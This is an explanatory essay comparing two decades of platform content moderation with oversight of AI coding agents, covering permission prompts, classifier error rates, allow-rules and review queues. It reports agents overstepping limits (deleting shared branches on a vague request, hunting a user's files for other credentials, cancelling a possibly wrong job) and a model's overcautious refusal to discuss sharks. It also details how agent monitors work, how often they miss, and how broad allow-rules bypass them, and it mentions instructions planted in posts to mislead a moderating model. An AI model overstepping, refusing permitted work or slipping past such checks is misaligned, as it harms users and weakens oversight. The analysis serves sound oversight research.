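# What two decades of content moderation teach about overseeing AI agents

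## How content moderation and AI agents work

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether material that users post breaks a platform's rules, and acting on the decision. At large companies, the people who run it belong to a profession called trust and safety, which also writes the rules and deals with fraud and other abuse. Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, in *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook for a Stanford course, distinguish this field from computer security. A hacker who gets private records out of a database breaks a control in the system, but a user can send a threat through a messaging service while the software works as its engineers intended.

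An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares ordinary language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act for the user with little supervision. Much of the harm that an agent can do comes from actions its access permits. An agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, usually does so with a valid password and a valid command, so someone still has to decide whether it should have deleted them. Platforms have made enormous numbers of similar decisions about users' posts over the past two decades.

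### One post through the loop

Moderation runs in a loop. A platform sets a rule, detects possible breaches, reviews them, and imposes a penalty if the reviewer finds a breach. An appeal may follow, which sometimes leads to a change in the rule. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision of June 2026, follows one post through most of these steps, including several that failed. Facebook set up and funded the Board in 2020 as an independent body to rule on disputed moderation decisions. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, also owns Instagram.

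In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's ban on sharing intimate images without consent applies when three conditions are met. The image must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose. And there must be a sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a police or media source, or a report from the person shown.

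The next day, an automated system that looks for harmful posts likely to go viral flagged the video. But Meta orders its review queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, and the video did not rank high enough for a person to review it. A few days later, two users reported it for pornography, but nobody reviewed their reports either. One of them appealed to Meta, again got no review, and then appealed to the Board, explaining that the video impersonated a friend who had not agreed to it.

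Specialists at Meta looked at the video only after the Board raised the case. They found no violation and restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no sign that the woman was a real person, and that a report from her would have changed its decision. About nine months after the post went up, the Board ordered Meta to remove it, holding that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. Reports had gone unread before. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta's Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* describes a 2024 case in which Meta's system closed a user's report about an explicit AI image of an Indian public figure after 48 hours without review, and then closed the appeal too.

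When Meta removes a post, it can also add a strike to the poster's account. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties for most violations on Facebook. The first strike brings a warning, and for the second to sixth, the user temporarily loses some features. The seventh stops the user from posting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and any later strike for 30. Users who keep breaking the rules after repeated warnings lose their accounts. If Meta finds it made a mistake, it restores the post and cancels the strike.

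The last step is deciding whether to change the rule itself. The Board wanted Meta to treat AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a sign in itself that the person depicted did not consent. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), Meta agreed to comply with the removal order within seven days but did not change the rule that had allowed the video. It said the new signal was not "operationally feasible" because it could lead reviewers to remove images that people share willingly.

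### Before publication, after it, and on complaint

A platform can review a post at three moments. The first is before publication, between upload and display, when software does nearly all of the review. The standard example is PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse. It converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into a grid and computes a number for each square. The resulting signature still matches after someone has altered the picture slightly. This method requires a list of known material to match against, so it cannot catch a new insult or a new scam.

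In review after publication, staff or software search content that is already visible, as the system that found the Instagram video did. Review on complaint waits for a user to report something. Finding cases this way takes the platform little effort, but it depends on someone noticing the post and bothering to report it. Most of what users report breaks no rule, because they report people they are quarrelling with or opinions they dislike.

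Large platforms have mostly let people post immediately and reviewed the posts later. This keeps conversation fast, but the platforms accept that some harm will happen before anyone reviews a post.

### From site administrators to language models

In the early years of the web, the people who ran a site or forum, often volunteers, removed what they thought harmful and blocked troublemakers. Many sites had no public rules and no way to appeal. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the field's professional association, almost no technology company had a dedicated team for this work before the early 2000s. American law left companies free to moderate as they saw fit, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from most liability both for what users post and for removing it in good faith.

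Social media grew too large for volunteers to moderate. In 2009 Dave Willner at Facebook wrote most of the company's first comprehensive internal rulebook, which was about 15,000 words long. He wanted any two moderators to reach the same judgment on the same post, which mattered more as the company opened offices in Dublin and Hyderabad and passed work to outside contractors. The company, now Meta, came to use more than 15,000 reviewers worldwide, according to its *Detecting violations*.

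Machine classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as allowed and not allowed, took over spam moderation first. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta extended this approach to every type of violation. Software would act first and remove posts that were extremely likely to break the rules, and people would review the harder and more serious cases. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and give them a way to contest the decision.

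Language models are now replacing many of the human reviewers. In May 2025 Meta reported that such models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60 percent. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the accompanying cut in contractors. A few months later language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta was aiming for 90 percent on some types of content by the end of the year. Some employees think this is too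 fast, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. People at Meta still write the rules and make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account.

### One agent task, step by step

An agent that writes software works in a cycle. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model's reply may contain tool calls, each of which is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the program can ask the user for permission before a sensitive call. It then runs the call and adds the result to the record the model works from, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Users can often set each tool to always allowed, allowed case by case, or forbidden.

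Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program's code, some stored on the user's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to select the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only those on their own machine.

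In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a tool call, before it runs commands or changes files. Listing the branches is harmless, so only the deletion prompt mattered in this task, and a user who had just approved a string of harmless commands could easily approve that one too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with such agents, suggests that the agent confirm the goal and scope before it starts. In this task, asking which branches the user meant would have been enough.

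Anthropic has since moved most of the approving to software. Users were accepting 97 percent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August, new sessions on most subscription plans have used a classifier instead. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, since the user can review those changes later. Nearly everything else, including most commands, goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The classifier should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

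The user is one of several possible supervisors. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set limits in advance, watched the agent as it worked, or checked the result afterwards, and how closely they checked depended on risk, trust and time pressure. An employer can choose the permission mode for its whole staff or switch the classifier off. The operator is the user or employer, whichever runs the agent and is responsible for it. The developer trains the model and writes the default rules on what to block. The site or service that the agent acts on can refuse a call even if the user has approved it. For example, a code server can protect chosen branches from deletion. A regulator will rarely see an individual tool call, but it can place duties on all the others, as the EU did with platforms.

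*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long task, so it divides the work between developers and the organisations that deploy agents. Developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask. Deploying organisations should decide when a person steps in, based on how risky and how reversible the action is. Kolt is less confident that monitoring can keep up with agents, given their speed and number. Dividing responsibility well is also harder for agents than for platforms. Meta writes its rules, detects breaches, imposes penalties and hears the first appeal. With an agent, those powers may be split among five parties, and each can assume that another is watching.

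### Counting the errors

However the parties share the work, some decisions will be wrong. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that enforcing rules on a large platform is always a matter of probability, so the platform has to choose which errors to accept and how many. Three measures describe that choice. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a reviewer or classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Prevalence is the share of all activity that breaks the rules, whether or not anyone caught it.

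When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, measured on 10,000 real tool calls, and a false negative rate of 17 percent, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 tool calls and assumes, for illustration, that 100 of them (1 percent) are dangerous.

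| | Dangerous calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 40 | 123 |
| Let through | 17 | 9,860 | 9,877 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About a third of the blocks in this example are mistakes, even though the classifier blocks only one harmless call in 250. If just 10 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, it would catch about 8 of them and still block about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Users would probably trust the classifier less, even though it would be just as good at telling dangerous calls from harmless ones.

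The 17 dangerous calls in the second row are harder to find because a log of blocked calls omits them. Platforms had the same difficulty with posts that nobody reported. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives this as a reason for tracking prevalence, since people sometimes see harmful posts mainly because nobody detected or reported them. Stamos and his co-authors recommend taking samples of everything on a platform from the beginning, because user reports are a poor guide to what is there.

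Much of the moderation system has already reappeared around agents, including written rules, classifiers that act first, people who handle the cases software cannot settle, and the same two error rates. But removing the Instagram video was still worth doing after nine months, whereas a deleted branch is gone as soon as the command runs, unless someone has kept a copy. A strike may also restrain a person who wants to keep an account, but it is unclear whom it would restrain when the offender is a model running in thousands of sessions at once. These differences leave open which parts of the loop still work when the item under review is an action.

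## Written rules and how they drift

The moderation loop begins with a rule, and Facebook's earliest rules were short. Until late 2008, new moderators learned little more than to take down whatever made them feel bad. They also had about a page of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, but the page didn't explain why.

Legal theorists would call "take down what feels bad" a standard. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard too, whereas a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. A sensible person can apply a standard to a case nobody foresaw, but two sensible people may apply it differently. A rule is easier to enforce and leaves less room for prejudice, but it catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, such as a driver going recklessly at 60 miles an hour in fog.

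YouTube and Facebook both moved from standards to rules as they grew. In mid-2006, a YouTube team of ten worked around the clock from one page of bullet points on topics such as animal abuse, blood and nudity. By that autumn, the page had become a six-page booklet. By 2011, users were uploading more than twice as much video as two years earlier, and YouTube had outsourced some of the work. Its moderators now had a long list of rules and exceptions that the company kept reissuing.

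### What a reviewer can see

Turning a standard into a rule requires replacing a judgment with something visible. Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's 2009 rulebook, explained that moderators will not agree on which photos show ugly clothes, but they will agree on which photos show an orange hat. His colleague Jud Hoffman applied this approach to threats of violence. Moderators looked for a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed any post that had three of the four. They would remove a post about shooting someone at the station tonight even if it was a joke between friends, but leave up "I'm going to kill you" because it has only a target.

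Some judgments depend on facts that aren't in the post. Bullying usually involves a history between two people and a difference in power, and a moderator sees neither. Facebook settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they disliked it. Hoffman was sure that some users exploited this rule.

People agree less than one might expect on how to classify even extreme material. Willner (2024), in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, describes an exercise at Facebook in which twelve full-time colleagues, who had worked on images of child sexual abuse for a year, sorted reported material without talking to one another. They agreed about 40 percent of the time. If that figure counts only the items on which all twelve agreed, any two of them would have agreed more often, but it is still low for a subject on which almost everyone shares the same values.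 Willner concludes that public debate spends too much time on what the rules should be and too little on how badly people sort things into categories.

A law professor in Willner's audience objected that applying a rule involves values at every step, so there may be no right answer for reviewers to converge on. Courts settle such questions for a while, through a process that people accept as legitimate. Willner granted that nobody can fully separate values from application, but he still thought that following instructions, whatever they are, is a skill, and that platforms lack it.

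More detailed rules are the obvious way to reduce disagreement, but they soon exceed what reviewers can remember. Willner puts the longest usable policy at five or six pages, because a reviewer who makes a thousand decisions a day cannot keep consulting a hundred pages. Facebook's hate speech guidelines alone ran to 200 pages, according to The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2019). As Willner describes it, reviewers read the rules once, use them a few times, and then work from a rough memory that is good enough to keep them out of trouble. When the rules change, reviewers lag behind. Many also leave before they have learned the rules well. At Airbnb, where Willner later worked on policy, people on the outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average.

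### Measuring agreement

Facebook tracked how well contractors followed its rules with a score it called accuracy. At a contractor's office in Phoenix described in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), one moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random for a second contractor to check, and Facebook employees then audited some of those checks. The target was 95 percent, and the office was at about 92. Samples this small make an individual's weekly score unreliable, since a moderator whose true rate was 92 percent could score anywhere from about 85 to 98 by chance.

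Miguel had a more basic complaint, that "accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both let through an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

A raw percentage can mislead even as a measure of agreement. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 posts and each flags 50, but only 25 posts are on both lists. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither flagged, or 95 percent of the posts. Most of this agreement is easy because nearly all the posts are harmless. If each reviewer had instead picked 50 posts at random without reading any, both would have flagged a given post with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would have passed it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, for an expected agreement of 90.5 percent.

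Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In all three cases below, the reviewers agree on 95 percent of posts.

| How two reviewers flag 1,000 posts | Posts they agree on | Kappa |
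|---|---|---|
| One flags 50, the other flags none | 950 | 0 |
| Each flags 50, with 25 in common | 950 | 0.47 |
| Each flags 500, with 475 in common | 950 | 0.90 |

The reviewer in the top row who flags nothing may not be paying attention. Kappa exposes that, but it doesn't reveal the heroin mistake, because two people who make the same mistake agree perfectly. If a whole office gradually starts to read a rule more strictly, kappa between its reviewers can stay high. To notice the change, a platform has to compare the reviewers' decisions with a fixed standard, such as a set of cases already decided by the people who wrote the rule.

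### Four ways a rule drifts

Policy drift is a growing gap between a rule's purpose and how people write or apply it. It can start when someone changes the text, people begin to read it differently, exceptions build up, or the world it describes changes.

Facebook often changed its written rules. Vice's *The Impossible Job*, which drew on leaked training material in 2018, found that the company had altered one hate speech presentation more than 20 times in five months, sometimes making several changes within a few days. Some edits were big enough that moderators needed retraining. Even an edit that improves the rules may widen the gap between rules and practice for a time, because reviewers go on applying the version they remember. Facebook also had no master file, so staff could update one document after a decision and leave another unchanged. After the company banned all praise for Ma Ba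 Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar, its guidelines for that country still told moderators to leave up posts supporting the group. Facebook corrected them only after The New York Times asked. Sometimes a company changes the aim of its rules as well as the wording, as Meta did when it loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025.

The interpretation of a rule can shift while its text stays the same. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerned two Instagram posts in which a transgender and non-binary couple, bare-chested with their nipples covered, raised money for surgery. Meta removed both under its rule against soliciting sex, which is meant to avoid helping traffickers and people who coerce others into sex. To catch disguised offers, Meta's internal guidance treated certain kinds of link as an offer, and the couple's fundraising link technically qualified. Human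 reviewers had cleared one of the posts after three users reported it, but another reviewer took it down after a fourth report. Meta admitted that some reviewers applied the guidance in an "overly-technical" way.

The nudity rule in the same case shows how exceptions accumulate. Meta banned uncovered female nipples except in breastfeeding, childbirth, medical settings and protest, and its internal guidance added at least 18 further factors. Reviewers sometimes had to judge how much scarring was visible on a chest. The Oversight Board called the exceptions "convoluted and poorly defined" and the policy unworkable. In a case about bare-chested Indigenous women, it also criticised Meta for combining a complete ban with ad hoc exceptions. Platforms usually add an exception in response to a real complaint. In January 2019, Newton reports, Facebook decided that "I hate all men" still broke its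 rules, but not when it came from someone who had just broken up with a boyfriend. Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, told Vice that the company had to weigh every such refinement against the extra errors it would cause.

Sometimes a rule goes out of date because nobody revises it as events change. When Facebook last updated its file on the Balkans, in 2016, the file still listed the Bosnian war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive, although police had arrested him five years earlier. Keeping up with events also creates new exceptions. In June 2018 Facebook told moderators by email to allow praise of the Taliban if the post mentioned the group's decision to join a ceasefire. Moderators then had to remember the exception, and someone would have to withdraw it when the ceasefire ended.

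### Rules given to a model

Classifiers used to add another delay. Older classifiers learned by copying human decisions, so a change of policy could require tens of thousands of new examples. Reviewers had to learn the new rule and label those posts before engineers could retrain the software, which also copied the reviewers' mistakes. Willner says this is why automated systems often didn't match a platform's official policy.

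A language model can work from the policy itself. The platform puts the text into the prompt, adds a post, and asks for a decision and a reason. The model can take in hundreds of pages and reads the current version every time, so someone can change the rule by editing a sentence. When Willner's team at OpenAI first got access to GPT-4, they took a week or two to get it to agree with his own decisions more than 90 percent of the time. That figure is raw agreement with one person, so its value depends on how hard the posts were. Willner also recalls challenging a model over a decision and finding that its answer fitted his policy better than his own did, which suggests that even a policy's author can be working from memory instead of the text.

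Policy teams can also test their wording. Willner compares the old way of drafting policy to astrology, because it took months to learn how thousands of moderators would react to a phrase. With a model, a team can run two versions of a policy over the same posts in an afternoon and read the cases where the results differ.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, accept that putting moderation rules in a prompt removes the need to retrain a model, but argue that a prompt is a weak way to govern one. The company that built the model often gives it instructions too, and the model is supposed to follow those over the platform's prompt if the two conflict, so the platform has only partial control. The model may not follow the prompt reliably, and people can plant instructions in their posts to mislead it. Careful writing and testing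 also take time, so changing a rule takes longer than editing a sentence.

Broad instructions cause trouble with both people and models. Facebook once gave reviewers in India a list of features that made a picture too sexual, then a general instruction to remove anything else that seemed sexually explicit. The reviewers began removing photos of people kissing. Willner says that at launch, ChatGPT would not give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it to avoid violence.

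A prompt may also drift in a way that a printed rulebook does not, because the same sentence can produce different decisions overnight if the platform switches to a new model. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their rules to suit whatever the current model handles well. They worry about losing the arguments in which moderators work out what a rule is for. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions, since a model cannot answer for a mistake. Meta has gone well beyond this by giving language models more than half of its review requests. The accountability problem is real, but the company can answer for its model's mistakes, as it should for a contractor's. The loss of argument seems harder to repair. A reviewer who thinks a rule is producing absurd results can complain to a colleague, but when a model applies the rule consistently, the policy team gets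 no such warning unless somebody reads the model's decisions.

### Standing permissions

Users of coding agents are again writing exceptions by hand. A user who tires of Claude Code's permission prompts can add an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets any command matching a pattern run without a prompt. The program compares the command with the pattern without anyone interpreting the rule, much as a moderator would look for a specific object, such as an orange hat.

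As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had a rule such as Bash(python:*), which covers every command that starts the programming language Python. Such a rule allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or run other commands. If these are percentages of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who had written an allow-rule had written one that let nearly any action run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

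In manual mode, the official rule is still that the agent asks first, but practice drifts from it as users add allow-rules as exceptions. In a typical case, an agent might stop for permission every time it runs a project's tests. The user, reasonably annoyed, writes a pattern wide enough to end the interruptions and leaves it in the file after finishing the job. A month later, the pattern might cover a task the user never had in mind. Some of the growth in allow-rules may come simply from people rarely deleting them, since the share of users who have one would then rise even if nobody became more careless.

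An allow-rule can also be an improvement. One that covers a single test command replaces dozens of barely read approvals with one deliberate decision. Allow-rules become dangerous when they cover too broad a pattern or last too long. This danger is harder to see than the clutter in Meta's nudity rule, which a policy team could read in one sitting, because allow-rules are scattered across individual users' settings files. An employer that does not manage those settings centrally may not know what its staff have allowed.

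Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands in place of the user, ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any code. But it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Narrower allow-rules still take effect before the classifier sees the command, and these can also become unsafe when circumstances change. A rule that lets an agent send code to a shared repository is harmless while the repository is private. Once someone makes it public, the same command publishes the company's code. The classifier now checks whether the destination is public before it approves such a command, but an allow-rule for the command may bypass that check.

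### Testing the remedies

Three remedies seem obvious: dating every version of a rule, re-running old cases after each change, and giving exceptions an expiry date. A mistake at Facebook is a good test of them. In 2017, the company wrote guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people on its list of dangerous individuals, partly because of international concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a Kurdish militant leader in solitary confinement in Turkey. In 2018, it moved to a new review system without transferring the guidance. Nobody noticed for three years, according to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*. Then an Instagram user appealed to the Board over the removal of a post about Öcalan's confinement, and Facebook found the missing guidance while preparing its reply.

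Facebook told the Board that it could not work out how many posts it had wrongly removed in the meantime. If the company had dated each version of the rule and stored with each decision the version the reviewer saw, it could have searched for removals made under the incomplete text. This is easy with a language model, because the platform can save the prompt and the model's version number with every decision. A team that keeps its agents' settings under version control can also look up who added an allow-rule and when. But someone has to check the dates. Moderators still had the Balkans file even though it had not been updated for two years.

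Re-running old cases would probably have caught the mistake in 2018, because a saved post about a prisoner's conditions would have changed from allowed to removed as soon as Facebook tested the new system. A total score could easily have hidden this change. If 10 of 1,000 saved cases concerned prison conditions, losing the guidance would have left 99 percent of the answers unchanged, so the platform has to check each exception separately. Someone also has to decide which changed answers are intended and whether the old ones were right. The Oversight Board asked Facebook to make sure that its classifiers were not learning from removals caused by the missing guidance. Saved cases don't help when the world changes, because a stored answer that treats Mladic as a fugitive goes out of date along with the rule.

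The same method works on an allow-rule before the user saves it. The program could compare the pattern with a list of commands that should always need approval, and show the user which ones the rule would allow. For `Bash(python:*)`, these would include a short Python program that deletes the whole project.

Expiry dates would have made the Öcalan case worse. An exception that lapsed after a year would have ended while Öcalan was still in prison, causing deliberately the same loss that Facebook caused by accident. An exception that protects what people may post should stay in force until someone reviews it, and its date should only prompt that review. An allow-rule can safely lapse by default, because the agent then goes back to asking and the user loses a few seconds. But many users will renew a permission without thinking if that takes a single click, so it would be better for the permission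 to end when the task does.

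## Filters, review queues and escalation

In late 2021 Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on posts. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) pointed out that even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million wrong decisions a day. Divided among 15,000 reviewers, 100 million decisions come to more than 6,600 per person per day, far more than anyone can read. Software therefore has to decide most cases alone, and the rest wait in a queue for a person.

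### From report to decision

Posts enter the review queue when a user reports them or a classifier scores them as likely to break a rule. A platform that lets software remove only near-certain violations, as Meta does, sets thresholds on the score. It might remove posts that score above 0.98, send those between 0.60 and 0.98 to reviewers, and leave the rest up. Lowering the upper threshold saves reviewers time, but more harmless posts are removed before anyone looks at them. Lowering the lower threshold catches more harmful posts but makes the queue longer.

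Software then sends each case to reviewers who know the subject and the language, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). The software also handles repeat reports, so reviewers don't have to decide the same case twice.

The platform then ranks the cases. Meta began doing this because its reviewers were spending most of their time on user reports, many of which concerned minor or harmless posts. A simple ranking can multiply severity, expected views and the likelihood of a violation. Suppose one post is 90 percent likely to be spam and will get another 1,000 views. A second is 20 percent likely to be a violent threat and will get another 20,000. If the platform treats a view of a threat as 50 times as harmful as a view of spam, the spam scores 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the possible threat scores 0.2 × 20,000 × 50 = 200,000. Reviewers see the possible threat first,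 even though it is probably not a threat. The weakness of any such ranking, as with the Instagram video that nobody reviewed, is that software makes the estimates before a person has seen the post.

Front-line reviewers escalate some cases because they lack the authority to decide them. Meta reserves certain rules for specialist teams that can consider outside context. Those teams can also leave up a post that breaks a rule if it is newsworthy, or if removing it would defeat the rule's purpose. Hard cases can go on to the people who write the rules, to lawyers, and finally to senior executives. How language models should escalate cases to people is less settled, and in October 2026 the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* asked for public comment on it.

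Another option is to ask more people of the same rank. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes a tool that sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time. If the third reviewer is brought in only when the first two disagree, each case takes 2.3 reviews on average. The gain shrinks if reviewers tend to misread the rule in the same way.

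### Why queues fail near capacity

Every extra review uses capacity, and a queue slows down well before capacity runs out. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to its decision:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are in cases per hour. The table shows the result for a team that can clear 100 cases an hour.

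| Cases arriving per hour | Average time per case | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |

The team is busy 90 percent of the time in the second row and 99 percent in the last, but the average time is ten times as long in the last row. Reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet period for a later burst of cases. They need spare capacity to clear the backlog, and a team that is nearly always busy has very little. The formula treats the team as a single very fast reviewer, so the times at the top of the table are too short for a real team, where one person might need a minute or more to read a case.

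A small addition to the team helps a lot at this point. With 99 cases arriving an hour, raising capacity from 100 to 110 cases an hour cuts the average time from an hour to about five and a half minutes. If 101 cases arrive an hour and capacity is 100, the average never stabilizes, because the backlog grows by about 24 cases a day for as long as the overload lasts.

Putting urgent cases first shifts the delay to the other cases. Suppose 50 of the 99 hourly arrivals are urgent, and reviewers interrupt other work to handle them. Urgent cases then take 1.2 minutes on average, the same as if there were no other cases, but the other 49 take two hours. The average over all cases is still one hour. This is worthwhile if the ranking is right, but a serious case that software mistakenly puts in the slow group waits longer than it would have with no ranking.

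### Cross-check

Meta built its cross-check programme to avoid removing posts by mistake, especially posts from prominent accounts. It started in 2013 with lists of users whose posts would get a second look before Meta took them down. Until September 2020 most employees could add a name, and by October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users, pages and other entities. The Wall Street Journal reported on the programme in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

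Meta usually acted at once when software or a reviewer found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, but if the user was on one of its lists, it left the post up and sent it for more review. The lists included politicians and government bodies, news organisations, businesses, celebrities, and accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake. When choosing whom to list, Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of an error. It had a team to make sure eligible government officials were enrolled, but no comprehensive way to find journalists or human rights defenders who needed the same protection. The United States and Canada accounted for 42 percent of the posts reviewed this way, but only 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users.

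A listed user's post could go through five reviews. After the original finding of a violation, a regional team with local knowledge looked at the post. If that team agreed, the post went to a central team with wider discretion, which often relied on the regional team's translations. The central team could bring in lawyers and policy staff, and in rare cases global leadership made the decision. If reviewers at any step after the first found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

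A chain like this reduces wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts up. Suppose two later reviewers are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of each other. Meta would remove only 1 percent of the harmless posts that entered the chain, since both reviewers would have to be wrong. But it would leave up 19 percent of the harmful ones, since a mistake by either reviewer would be enough. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err towards leaving these posts up because of "the perception of censorship."

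The reviews were also slow. Meta's target for the regional team was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One review took 222 days. The posts stayed fully visible during review, including the early period when a post gets most of its views.

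In the best-known case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video showing intimate images of another person without consent. The video was online for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The Board could not see how such a post, from an account with over 100 million followers, had failed to reach the front of the queue if the queue was ranked at all. Meta would normally have disabled an account for this violation, but it only removed the content.

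Meta had meanwhile added a second route into cross-check, using software to flag posts by any user that Meta might be about to remove by mistake. Listed accounts were guaranteed a review, so the flagged posts got whatever review capacity was left. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision. When reviewers reached one, they found no violation 70 to 80 percent of the time. The rate may have been lower among the posts they never reached, because the software ranked posts partly by how likely a mistake was. The Board still thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of these unreviewed posts.

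Both routes had more cases than reviewers could handle, and the default determined who was harmed by the shortage. A celebrity's harmful post stayed up until someone had time to review it, while ordinary users had harmless posts removed because no reviewer was available to check them. The Board wanted Meta to hide the most severe content during review and to stop running the programme with a backlog. It warned against shortening the queue by having the software select fewer posts.

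In its reply, Meta agreed to clear the backlog and said it already removed some extremely severe content while review was pending. By mid-2023 it had cleared the queues for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90 percent of cases created in the first half of that year, resolution took 96 percent less time than in the previous six months. This figure excludes a tenth of cases, and a few slow decisions can cause much of the harm. Meta declined to publish how many views posts received before it removed them, which would have measured that harm more directly.

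### Auto mode's two checks

Claude Code's auto mode makes the same kind of selection, but before an action takes effect. It sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third goes to the classifier. The first tier covers reads and actions permitted by narrow allow-rules, the second covers edits inside the project, and the third covers everything else, including web requests and launching other agents to do part of the task.

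The classifier is a language model that can check a call twice. On the first pass, it is instructed to block if in doubt and gives only a yes-or-no answer. Most calls pass this check and run. If the first pass flags a call, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Only the final instruction changes between passes, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

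The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on systems other people share. A few narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing software the project already lists. The classifier then considers whether the user authorised the action. It is supposed to judge what a command would do, even if the wording looks harmless, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to assess the script.

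Anthropic gives examples of actions that such rules should catch. In one, an agent got an error when it tried to log in, and began searching the user's files for other credentials instead of asking. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic's published error rates from March 2026 show what each pass contributes.

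| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

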